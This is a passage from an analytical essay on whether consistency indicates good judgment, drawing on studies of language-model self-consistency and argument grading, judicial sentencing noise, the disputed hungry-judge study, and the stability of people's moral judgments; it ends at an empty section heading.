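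A related rule applies to psychological tests. A test is valid if its scores track what it is meant to measure, and reliable, in the statistical sense, if it gives similar scores each time. When both are expressed as correlations, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability, because the random part of each score cannot track anything. A test with a reliability of 0.49 therefore has a validity of at most 0.7. A reliability of 1 removes the limit but does not make the test valid. For example, a tape measure gives very reliable readings of people's height, but those readings would not be a valid measure of their honesty.

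*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) nevertheless proposes using consistency to judge how far a language model's answers can be trusted. The method would rewrite a question's context in ways that shouldn't change the answer, then measure the answer's credibility by the share of versions on which it stays the same. An answer that changes with the wording deserves less trust, but a model that has learned a common falsehood may repeat it however the question is worded.

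In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something and later check their own work. For example, a model might have to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the new question. The more self-consistent models more often repeated medical errors that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for scores on standard tests. Ten models are too few to establish a general law, and the correlation does not mean that consistency caused the errors. But someone who had picked the most consistent of these models for medical advice would probably have picked one of the more mistaken ones.

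### Judging without an answer key

Physicians can identify medical errors, but many moral questions have no comparable authority. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "conceptual" for questions that have no accessible right answer and no widely accepted method for settling them, but on which people can make progress by argument. One of its examples is whether utilitarianism is true.

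John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, gave consistency a definite but limited role. He defined competent judges as people of normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, listen to reasons and can imagine others' interests as if they were their own. He did not define them by their verdicts, because he wanted to test moral principles against those verdicts and the test would then be circular. He used only their "considered" verdicts, those in which the judge has nothing to gain or fear, has looked into the facts and heard both sides, and feels certain without having derived the verdict from a theory.

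For Rawls, a considered judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have given the same verdict on similar cases. If a third of them decided one way, a third the other way, and the rest did not know, none of their verdicts would count. He thought it unreasonable to be confident that a judgment is correct when competent people disagree about it. He treated stability as necessary but not sufficient for a verdict to count. A single machine that always gave the same answer would not meet his test, because the test requires agreement among many judges.

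The next step was to look for principles that would yield the same verdicts as the considered judgments. Rawls expected that individual quirks would tend to cancel out if the judgments came from many people and covered many kinds of case. He also allowed that a whole class of considered judgments could be mistaken. For example, competent people often blame others for traits those others could not have avoided. When shown that this conflicts with the rule against blaming people for what they could not help, competent people often withdraw the blame and keep the rule.

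According to *Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls*, Rawls's method soon moved towards coherence, in which judgments and principles support one another and none has a privileged place. The familiar worry is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be wrong. One of Rawls's own examples illustrates this, though he used it for a different purpose. The Inquisition defended itself by claiming that heretics' teaching led others to damnation. An inquisitor who believed this could have treated every heretic alike and always acted on his principles, so checking his verdicts for consistency would have revealed nothing wrong. Rawls objected that there was no acceptable evidence for the belief.

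Kahneman told Nesterak that gut feeling makes people confident by removing complications to create a simple, coherent story. If he is right, a judge may feel surest of a verdict when she has left something out, so Rawls's requirement that judges feel certain is not much help here.

Probabilities can also be coherent without being accurate. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates checks on whether a model's stated confidence obeys the laws of probability from checks on whether it tracks the truth. A forecaster in a desert who announces a 70 percent chance of rain and a 30 percent chance of no rain every day would pass the first kind of check but fail the second.

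### Do better graders grade more consistently?

Even if consistency proves nothing by itself, it could be a useful clue if better judges tended to be more consistent. Researchers can test this on arguments, which Cooper and colleagues think are easier to grade than conclusions. Their dataset contains short texts that defend a position, and criticisms of those texts that experts graded from 0 to 1. People can agree on these grades without agreeing on what morality requires. In one example, the text claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic replies that the statement about what she believes already contains an "ought". The experts gave this about 0, because that statement only reports a belief. Another critic replies that the "ought" enters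 with the claim that all her beliefs are true, and the experts gave this about 1.

The experts' grades are somewhat noisy too. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its grades and the experts' average. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that, because of this noise, even an ideal grader would score only about 85. By the square-root rule, a maximum correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72 for the experts' grades.

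In a post on the forum LessWrong, Oesterheld used the dataset to ask whether models that grade arguments better also grade them more consistently. He had models reword criticisms, approved 398 of the new versions himself, and asked each model he tested to grade the old and new versions 20 to 40 times. His measure of inconsistency starts from the squared difference between a model's average grades for the two versions. Chance makes the averages of small samples differ a little even if the true averages are equal, so he subtracted the amount expected from chance. He then divided by the variance of the model's grades across the whole dataset, because otherwise a model that gave every criticism 0.5 would look perfectly consistent.

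He measured grading skill by ranking error. Whenever a model ranked two criticisms of the same text in the opposite order from the human expert, it received a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's two grades.

Among 32 models, those with a lower ranking error tended to be more consistent. The correlation was 0.38, so differences in consistency account for about 14 percent of the variation in ranking error. Oesterheld left out one extremely inconsistent model, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be chance. A correlation based only on the models' rank order barely changes, from 0.36 to 0.35. GPT 4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, was among the most consistent. A commenter on Oesterheld's post, who had studied rewording with colleagues, suspected that general ability explained much of the result, since more capable models are also more consistent.

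Oesterheld's other experiment avoids that problem by keeping the model the same and changing the instructions. With 116 randomly assembled prompts and settings, versions of GPT 5 Nano that graded more consistently also graded slightly better, with a correlation of 0.24. For Haiku 3, an older Anthropic model, the correlation was 0.03, but Anthropic retired the model before he could finish. He concluded that there seems to be a weak link between consistency and grading quality.

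*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a grader whose consistency did not reveal its faults. The researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B to grade criticisms with a single digit and computed its average grade from its probabilities. The grades barely changed when the researchers reworded the criticisms. Yet the model gave 0.9 or more to 29 percent of the model-written criticisms that the expert considered nearly worthless. That figure may exaggerate the fault, because the dataset's makers had selected such criticisms partly for having fooled other models. After training on the experts' grades, the model gave none of those criticisms 0.9 or more, but its grades were about as steady under rewording as before, so a test of consistency would hardly have distinguished the two versions.

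The link between skill and consistency may also depend on the kind of consistency. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested whether models' probabilities follow logical rules, such as that a conclusion is at least as likely as a premise that implies it. On some of these tests, larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

### More than one reasonable verdict

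The burglary example has so far assumed a single right sentence, but many judges would say that several sentences are reasonable. Kahneman's definition of noise allows for this, since it covers only unwanted variability. If any sentence within a certain range is acceptable, the error of a sentence outside it is its distance from the nearest acceptable one. The table gives the resulting mean squared error for the original court, where half the judges give 6 months and half give 18, and for the two machines.

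| Acceptable sentences | Court | Machine that gives 15 | Machine that gives 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months only | 36 | 9 | 49 |
| 9 to 15 months | 9 | 0 | 16 |
| 6 to 18 months | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the widest range of acceptable sentences, the court makes no errors, so a consistent machine has none to correct. When a range of sentences is acceptable, different sentences in like cases prove that at least one is wrong only if they differ by more than the width of the range. If the range spans 12 months, a judge who gives one burglar 4 months and another 18 in a like case must have made a mistake, even if nobody knows where the range begins.

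The objection from tolerance is strongest where judges differ because they hold defensible views about punishment, and weaker for occasion noise. A judge who gives one burglar 6 months on Monday and a similar burglar 18 on Thursday, for no reason she could state, has no such view to defend. Each sentence may be acceptable by itself, but the second burglar can still complain, as Hale could about getting nine months when Webb got three.

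Rawls approved of lotteries only when equal claims cannot be satisfied equally. On this view, a coin toss can be a fair way to allocate the last place in the addiction programme, but drawing a judge is not a fair way to sentence the two burglars, because the court can give both of them 12 months.

Someone also has to decide how wide the range of reasonable sentences is. If a court counts whatever sentences its judges already give as reasonable, more disagreement among them widens the range and leaves less noise to find. The range needs some other basis, such as a statute or an argument about what the crime deserves.

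## How much human judges differ from one another and from themselves

Premise 2 of the argument for the machine is that human judges often reach different verdicts in like cases because of features that should not matter. In court, the easiest of these features to test is which judge a defendant gets. If many judges sentence the same defendant from the same file, the differences between their sentences cannot come from the case.

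### Many judges, one file

Poland's examination for aspiring judges has unintentionally served as this test for decades. Candidates have 390 minutes to read a court file of over 100 pages, choose a sentence and justify it at length. For *Noise in Judicial Decision-Making*, Uhl and Pickett (2025) collected the answers of 232 candidates who had all sentenced the same defendant.

According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 percent of the candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent a prison term without suspension and 5 percent a fine. The Institute does not say what the other 2 percent chose. On these figures, two candidates picked at random would choose the same kind of punishment about 39 percent of the time. Candidates who agreed on the kind often disagreed on the amount, with prison terms running from a few months to several years. Uhl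 and Pickett write that for the same theft some would drop the proceedings or impose a fine worth six Big Macs, while others would give four months in prison or 300 hours of community service.

Earlier researchers usually gave judges a few lines about an invented crime and asked what they would do. Uhl calls the answers "cheap talk", because a careless answer has no consequences for the judge and researchers may mistake inattention for disagreement. The Polish candidates had a strong reason to concentrate, since the result affected their careers. They were also all starting their careers, so differences in experience can explain little of the variation.

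But the candidates were not yet judges, and had only the statute and the file to go on. A sitting judge also hears what sentences colleagues give for similar crimes and finds out when a higher court thinks a sentence is wrong, and this feedback could make judges' sentences more similar. Some candidates may also have chosen the sentence easiest to justify to an examiner, which may differ from the one they would give a defendant in court.

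Some older evidence bears on whether experience helps. In 1974 fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont agreed to sentence the same defendants on paper. They worked from presentence reports, which probation officers write to describe the crime and the offender to the court. Most of these were real reports with the names changed. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, found that in 16 of 20 typical cases the judges did not all agree on whether the defendant should go to prison. In one case the sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, with a dozen judges giving 15 years or more and another dozen giving 8 or less. In another case one judge chose three years in prison and another would have suspended the sentence if the defendant left the country.

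Parole would have narrowed these gaps, but the defendant who faced 3 to 20 years would still have become eligible for release after anywhere from one year to six years and eight months. Judges with long experience on the federal bench disagreed about as much as the others. So we have little reason to expect the Polish candidates to converge just by gaining experience, though judges who get regular feedback from their court might agree more than the American judges of 1974 did.

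### Severity and taste

A nationwide survey of US federal judges gives an idea of how much of the scatter is level noise (some judges are harsher overall) and how much is pattern noise (judges are harsher on different things). For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 judges in 1979 and asked each to sentence 16 invented offenders, eight bank robbers and eight fraudsters. A card gave seven facts about each offender. For example, one was between 18 and 24, had no criminal record, followed others' lead in a bank robbery, and pleaded guilty. Someone was seriously hurt, and the robbers took less than $1,000.

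The main analysis covers 208 of the judges. If they had agreed perfectly, the facts on the cards would have accounted for all the variation in prison terms, measured by squared distance from the average. The facts accounted for 45 percent. Differences in the judges' overall severity, or level noise, accounted for another 21 percent. The remaining 34 percent came from combinations of judge and case, and Clancy and colleagues trace about 23 points of it to judges reacting differently to the same fact. The judges disagreed most about how much worse bank robbery is than fraud. Level noise and pattern noise were therefore about equally large.

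Partridge and Eldridge had found a slightly different pattern, in which almost all of their judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, and the few who were always severe or always lenient contributed little to the disparity. Geography may explain part of the difference. Clancy and colleagues found that judges in the South gave substantially longer terms than others, and Partridge and Eldridge's experiment, confined to three north-eastern states, could not have detected that.

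The 1981 survey has the weakness that Uhl complains of. Each judge sentenced 16 offenders in an interview of about ninety minutes, with seven facts about each offender, and the judges might have disagreed less if they had known more. Clancy and colleagues say that their figures indicate the degree of disagreement and do not measure disparity in real sentences. They do not mention that a judge in a stern mood on the day of the interview would have been stern in all 16 cases, and that the analysis would have counted this as lasting severity.

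Still, the survey interviewers also asked the judges what they wanted to achieve, which the Polish examination did not cover. Each judge named a main purpose for four of the sentences. For the young robber described above, 39 percent mainly wanted to deter other people from robbing banks, 25 percent wanted to rehabilitate him, and the rest were divided among deterring him personally, punishing him as he deserved and keeping him off the streets. A majority of judges agreed on a main purpose in only three of the 16 cases. In about half the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave significantly longer prison terms than judges who wanted to reform him. The judges named their purposes after choosing the sentences, so some may have picked a purpose to fit the sentence.

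Judges disagreed about how harsh a given punishment is. Two judges who think a crime equally serious can still give different prison terms, because one regards three years as a heavy sentence and the other as a moderate one. When Clancy and colleagues combined prison, supervision and fines into a single scale of severity, these differences accounted for more of the variation than the facts of the case did.

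The reasons judges differ matter for premise 2, which is about features that should make no difference. A judge who gives a robber a longer prison term because she believes in deterrence has a reason that many thoughtful people would accept. In a subsample of 116 judges, their views about the purposes of punishment and how well the system achieves them, their politics, their region and a few other traits together accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in their average prison terms. So a good deal of what looks like noise to a defendant is disagreement about punishment. Either way, he did not choose the judge, and the judge's belief in deterrence is not a fact about his crime.

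### Real sentences

Real cases avoid the artificiality of cards and examinations, but no two judges sentence the same person. Researchers can instead compare the average sentences of judges who receive similar mixtures of cases. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that the average sentences of two typical federal judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987, and by about 11 percent after federal sentencing guidelines came in.

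A gap of 4.9 months between judges' average sentences seems small compared with the difference between 3 years and 20 that a single defendant might face. But averages hide pattern noise, which is variation in how judges treat particular kinds of cases. Suppose Judge Smith gives burglars two years more than Judge Jones does, and fraudsters two years less. If they hear as many burglaries as frauds, their averages will be equal, but every defendant's sentence will still differ by two years depending on the judge. Comparing average sentences can therefore make a court look much more uniform than it is.

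TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compared the sentences federal judges gave for similar kinds of crime from 2007 to 2011. It reported significant unexplained differences between judges of the same courthouse in at least three-quarters of the country's federal districts. "Unexplained" means only that the facts recorded in the database did not account for the differences, and case files contain much more information than the database does.

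*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts to test how well computer models could predict judges' decisions. The rulings were on where children should live after their parents separate, an area in which the law gives judges few firm rules. Zambrano trained some models on the rulings of a single judge and another on the rulings of many judges. The single-judge models predicted their own judge better, even though the general model had 20 to 100 times as much data. The best of them scored about 93 out of 100 on a common measure of predictive accuracy, against 83 for the general model. Zambrano takes this as a sign that judges have stable habits of their own. They probably do, but a model trained on one judge's rulings may also have learned partly about the families in that judge's town.

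### One judge, similar cases

Occasion noise is harder to study. The clean test would be to put the same file before the same judge twice. The Polish examiners had no reason to do this. Clancy and colleagues did not measure occasion noise either, and noted that their results probably understated disparity because they left it out.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions that 21 magistrates made in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. The magistrates decided whether an arrested person could go free on a personal bond, which is a promise to return to court, or had to put up money. The researchers paired decisions on similar cases and checked whether the outcomes matched. The outcomes matched about 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate had decided both cases and about 55 percent of the time when different magistrates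 had.

Manchanda and colleagues count two cases as similar if they are close in the court's records, with more weight on the offence, the defendant's age and a few other items. This is the distance function from Dwork's formula, and it can only measure what the clerks wrote down. In one pair of cases, both defendants faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate released the first on a personal bond and refused one to the second. The two cases look much the same in the database, but hardly anyone who read both files would call them alike. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a magistrate contradicts himself in a quarter of his cases.

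The researchers also looked for decisions that no good simple model of the magistrate's other rulings could predict, and found that about 18 percent of cases fit this description. They read a sample of 100 of these and found an explanation for every one, such as a mistake on the form, charges the magistrate knew of in another county, or a detail from the hearing that never reached the database. This is good evidence that the records omit things magistrates care about, but weaker evidence that magistrates are consistent, because someone who has decided on a whim can usually find a detail to mention in the written reasons.

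Two features of the calculation make the magistrates look more consistent than they were. The researchers removed the unpredictable decisions, those in which a magistrate departed from his usual pattern, before comparing similar cases. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all the cases. Someone who refused at random at that rate would give the same answer in two cases about 71 percent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²), only 5 points below the magistrates' 76 percent.

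The same arithmetic applies to the 55 percent agreement between magistrates, which Manchanda and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. That description would be right if the magistrates granted half the requests. If they had all refused at the same overall rate, even unrelated decisions would have matched more than 55 percent of the time. The low figure suggests that some refuse far more readily than others.

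The bail data show more convincingly that each magistrate follows a pattern and that the patterns differ. With the unpredictable cases excluded, at least 85 percent of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates could be reproduced by asking no more than five yes-or-no questions per case, about such things as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. But a model of one magistrate often failed on another's cases. The models of the magistrates labelled Judge 4 and Judge 9 gave opposite answers for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger, which looks much more like stable pattern noise than like changes in the judges' moods.

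### Hungry judges

The best-known evidence that individual judges are inconsistent comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 decisions by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests for early release. The decisions were made on fifty days over ten months. The judges took just under six minutes per case on average and stopped each day for a late breakfast and for lunch. They granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of each session. The share fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and colleagues concluded that making repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then fell back on the easier choice of denying the request.

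People who want computers in the courts often cite the finding that judges are much less generous just before lunch. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, quotes the economist Jennifer Doleac, who used it to answer worries about biased algorithms. He argues that nobody should use the study this way, and most of his article explains why he does not believe the finding.

The effect is very large. The psychologist Daniel Lakens remarked that if hunger affected people's minds this much, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45. An effect this large can be real, but other researchers soon found a more ordinary explanation.

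Danziger and colleagues had assumed that the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed the people who ran the hearings and learned that the judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, usually came last. A lawyer with several clients could also choose the order of their cases, and might well begin with the strongest. Danziger and colleagues replied that their result held after they accounted for legal representation, but they did not say how much smaller it became. They could check the order of the prisons on only five of the fifty days.

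Andreas Glöckner, a social psychologist, showed that the drop in granted requests that Danziger and colleagues found before breaks could appear even if the judges never got tired. Granting a request took longer than refusing one. Suppose a refusal takes five minutes, a grant takes seven, and six minutes remain before lunch. A judge who can guess the length of the next case from the thickness of its file will hear it only if it is likely to be a refusal. The last cases before each break will then be mostly refusals. Glöckner simulated 10,000 randomly ordered cases under a sixty-minute limit, with 36 percent of requests deserving a grant, and the share of grants dropped sharply towards the end of the session. In the simulation, leaving out the last 5 percent of cases, as Danziger and colleagues had done, made the drop look steeper.

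Chatziathanasiou's conclusion that on this evidence there is no hungry-judge effect goes slightly too far. The simulation shows that a tireless judge could produce the pattern, and the interviews make it likely that scheduling produced much of it, but neither shows that the Israeli judges were as careful at noon as at nine. A fairer conclusion is that the study gives us no good estimate of how fatigue affects judges.

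He objects to using the study as an argument for AI partly because people who think judges send prisoners back to their cells out of hunger will see almost any machine as an improvement and give less attention to its risks. He mentions software that leaves out race but counts factors correlated with it, commercial systems whose inner workings are hard to check, and judges who defer too readily to a recommendation. He also worries about trust in the courts. German far-right populists have used the study to demand a "diet" for judges, by which they meant less money.

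I think he is right about this study, and he does not claim more than that. He grants that human bias might still be a valid reason to give judges automated help. Someone who defends premise 2 can drop the evidence about hungry judges and still use the evidence about Polish candidates.

### Weather and politics

Other researchers have looked for effects of sleepiness and sports results on sentencing, and of the weather on asylum decisions. Chatziathanasiou finds this work valuable but says it has methodological problems, and that scholars such as Holger Spamann have regularly dismantled such studies.

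Such stories are easy to believe because most people have felt irritable when hungry or after sleeping badly. That may be why so many readers of the parole study never asked how the court had ordered its cases.

There is much better evidence that judges' political views influence their decisions. Chatziathanasiou, who is sceptical of most claims about what sways judges, considers the large body of work on ideology in the United States Supreme Court robust, unlike the research on hunger and weather. The 1981 survey found that trial judges who called themselves liberal gave less prison time than those who called themselves conservative. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed experiments and field studies and concluded that the demographic characteristics of both judges and litigants affect decisions.

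Of those last two influences, race is the more troubling. A judge's politics may express a considered view of what punishment is for, but a litigant's race should make no difference to the verdict, and a judge who responds to it may do so consistently from one day to the next. The bail study offers a possible example. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most useful predictors for 12 of the 21 magistrates. This does not prove that race influenced them, because it may stand in for something missing from the database. But if race did influence them, testing whether each magistrate agreed with himself would not have exposed the problem.

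### Which part of the evidence is solid

It is well established that judges who read the same file disagree, often about whether to imprison someone at all. Partridge and Eldridge found this among sitting judges who read mostly real reports, Clancy and colleagues among sitting judges who read brief descriptions, and Uhl and Pickett among beginners who had a full file and high stakes. Each design has a weakness that another lacks, and the first and last studies are half a century apart. The size of the disagreement in everyday sentencing remains uncertain, because prosecutors, appeals and parole all affect the time a prisoner serves.

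The evidence that one judge would decide the same case differently on different days is much weaker than the evidence that judges differ from one another. The bail study cannot separate this inconsistency from real differences between the cases, and the parole study's findings have not held up under scrutiny. Judges' decisions probably do vary from day to day, but nobody has measured by how much in a courtroom.

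Premise 2 doesn't depend on judges having off days. If Smith is always stricter than Jones, two similar thieves will still get different sentences depending on which judge is on duty. But this somewhat changes the argument for using a machine. People often recommend machines because they don't get tired or hungry, which would remove the kind of human inconsistency for which we have the least evidence. The well-documented kind comes from lasting disagreement between judges, much of it about what punishment is for. A machine could remove that inconsistency only by giving everyone the sentences that follow from one set of views.

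## How stable people's moral judgments are

Psychologists have measured how much a person's moral judgments vary over time by asking volunteers a moral question and asking it again about a week later.

### The same dilemma a week later

Most of this work uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people only by sacrificing another. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one.

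In a study reported in 2017, the psychologist Erik Helzer and his colleagues asked 122 adults about five such dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, which the researchers considered highly consistent. But a person's average can stay the same even when their individual answers change. Someone who approved of flipping the switch and disapproved of another sacrifice, then reversed both answers a week later, would have the same average.

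In a 2023 study, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all British, to rate the sacrifice in each of six moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later, the same people rated the same sacrifices, with the characters renamed to make earlier answers harder to remember. The overall correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. But 49 percent of the ratings had changed, and 14 percent had crossed the midpoint, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8 to 20 percent, depending on the dilemma, and the average crossing covered about half the scale. Still, 46 percent of participants did not change sides on any dilemma.

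In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that people's responses to moral dilemmas were about as stable as their responses to two questionnaires about their general moral views. This held on three different measures, even though dilemmas such as trolley problems are meant to be hard.

### Ten rounds of the same kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Volunteers made 60 such choices in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session, and twice per session in the larger of two experiments. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repetition harder to notice. The larger experiment recruited 82 people, but its results come only from the 52 who answered at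 least half of the questions, and those who dropped out may have had less stable judgments.

Three of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, both patients would gain ten years of life, but one had waited seven years for a kidney and the other, who was also morbidly obese, had waited one. Nearly everyone consistently chose the patient who had waited longer. People disagreed about the other three pairs. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years and the second 20, but the second had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours afterwards. About 63 percent of the answers favoured the first patient.

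Boerstler and colleagues measured stability by how often a person made their more frequent choice on a pair. Stability averaged at least 99 percent for the easy pairs and 86 to 88 percent for the contested ones. Only five of the 52 people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

This measure makes people look steadier than a test–retest figure would. Someone who chooses the first patient eight times out of ten counts as 80 percent stable, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of her answers disagree, which is 36 percent. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that two answers from one person to the same contested question differed roughly 17 to 20 percent of the time. Two answers from different people differed 40 to 50 percent of the time. As in the courts, answers varied much more between people than within one person.

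### Changed minds and close calls

A person who gives a new answer after a week may have thought of a better one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a better answer should last, so they asked the same people a third time and got usable answers from 241. The odds of changing sides in the third session were nearly five times as high for people who had changed sides between the first two sessions as for the others. Only 16 percent of the participants said they had changed their minds about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for only about a fifth of the changes of side. People are not very good at reporting why they made a judgment, but both findings suggest that most of the changes did not come from new reasons.

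People's inconsistent answers were probably not careless either. In the kidney experiment, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one contested pair compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer. They could also correct a choice before confirming it, but did so less than 2 percent of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues think that many of the unstable answers were close calls. They used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact, such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list, and added up the weights to score each patient. People's answers tended to be less stable when the two patients' scores were closer. On the contested pairs, the correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43. The test is slightly circular, because answers to the repeated questions helped to determine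 the weights. Still, it makes sense that a person who finds two patients almost equally deserving will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other.

If two patients have almost equal claims to a kidney, choosing differently on different days is rather like tossing a coin between them and isn't necessarily a mistake. This defence is harder to make in a sacrificial dilemma, at least for someone who says one week that a bystander definitely should kill one person to save five and the next week that he definitely should not.

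People's general priorities also seemed to vary from session to session. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and used it to predict the person's choice for each of the 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Models from different sessions with the same person made the same prediction about 80 percent of the time. However, models trained on the answers of an imaginary person who always followed one fixed rule did so only 89 percent of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's priorities exactly. Only about half of the disagreement between a person's sessions is therefore likely to come from the person's own inconsistency.

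### Disgust and clean hands

Much of the case against human judgment has rested on the idea that irrelevant moods, most often disgust, can change people's answers. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word such as "often", and found that they judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained the word. Simone Schnall and her colleagues later reported similar effects from a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk and a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a man searches a revolting toilet, although the desk and the film affected only people who paid close attention to their bodies. Others found that a bitter drink made people harsher. Schnall and two colleagues also reported that washing one's hands after watching the film made people more lenient.

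Many of these results did not hold up. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (2014) describes how two of the cleanliness experiments were repeated with the original materials and enough participants to have a better than 99 percent chance of detecting effects of the original size. It reports no evidence that cleanliness made people more lenient. Schnall objected that so many participants had chosen the harshest ratings that there was little room for a difference to appear. Later results are mixed. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience*, part of a public record of replications, lists an online experiment with 214 people in which thoughts of cleanliness made participants more lenient when they put little effort into the task, and another experiment that was inconclusive.

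*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 experiments on disgust, 19 of them unpublished. Overall, the average moral judgments of the disgusted and undisgusted groups differed by 0.11 standard deviations. The difference was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers or journals were more willing to publish positive results. Landy and Goodwin used a standard method to estimate which small studies were missing from the published set. After they added ten imaginary studies, the difference was −0.01. Because the method relies on guesses about unseen studies, this does not prove that the effect is zero.

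Suppose that people's attitudes to some act follow a bell curve, and that half of a group would condemn it when they have not been made to feel disgust. An effect of 0.11 standard deviations would mean that about 54 percent of a disgusted group would condemn it. By comparison, participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study changed sides on 14 percent of their answers when nobody was trying to influence them.

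Another reason Landy and Goodwin regard 0.11 as an upper bound is that people seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that annoyance, itself a kind of moral disapproval, may make their other judgments harsher. In their data, disgusting tastes and smells had stronger effects than pictures or imagined scenes, and the bitter drink had one of the largest effects. But the original drink experiment had only 57 participants, and *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, a replication by many laboratories, found little or no support for the effect. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two more experiments, with 87 and 510 participants, whose results favour the hypothesis of no effect.

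A more recent review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), seems to conflict with this finding. It combined 101 studies and found an effect of 0.40, more than three times Landy and Goodwin's. However, 49 of the studies were correlational, and many of these tested whether people who are easily disgusted have stricter moral views than people who are not. Salvo and colleagues found that this lasting sensitivity was more strongly linked to moral attitudes than temporary disgust was. They also included only peer-reviewed publications, which excluded unpublished experiments, the kind in which Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect.

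The two reviews are compatible if easily disgusted people are somewhat stricter in general but a bad smell has little effect on anyone's moral judgments. Disgust would then explain very little of why one person's judgments vary, though it may help explain differences between people. The effect of temporary disgust is probably between zero and 0.11, and the evidence does not allow a more precise estimate.

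### Order, wording and the experts

The evidence for effects of order and wording is better. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same outcomes were described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, only 22 percent chose the certain option.

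In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers, who compare cases professionally, resist such influences better than other people. They gave pairs of moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups about equally. One pair consisted of the switch dilemma and a variant in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. Philosophers who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order also influenced which general moral principles philosophers endorsed afterwards.

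In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers again, using a version of the disease problem as well as trolley cases. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. Neither this nor familiarity with the problems reduced the effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or were experts on the issue, were just as susceptible as the others.

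The order effect in the trolley cases may come partly from people's attempts to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may feel obliged to condemn flipping the switch too, because each act kills one person to save five. Someone who first approves of flipping the switch can still condemn the push. If so, trying to treat the two cases alike in one sitting can lead people who saw them in different orders to judge the same case differently.

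### Do framing effects discredit intuition?

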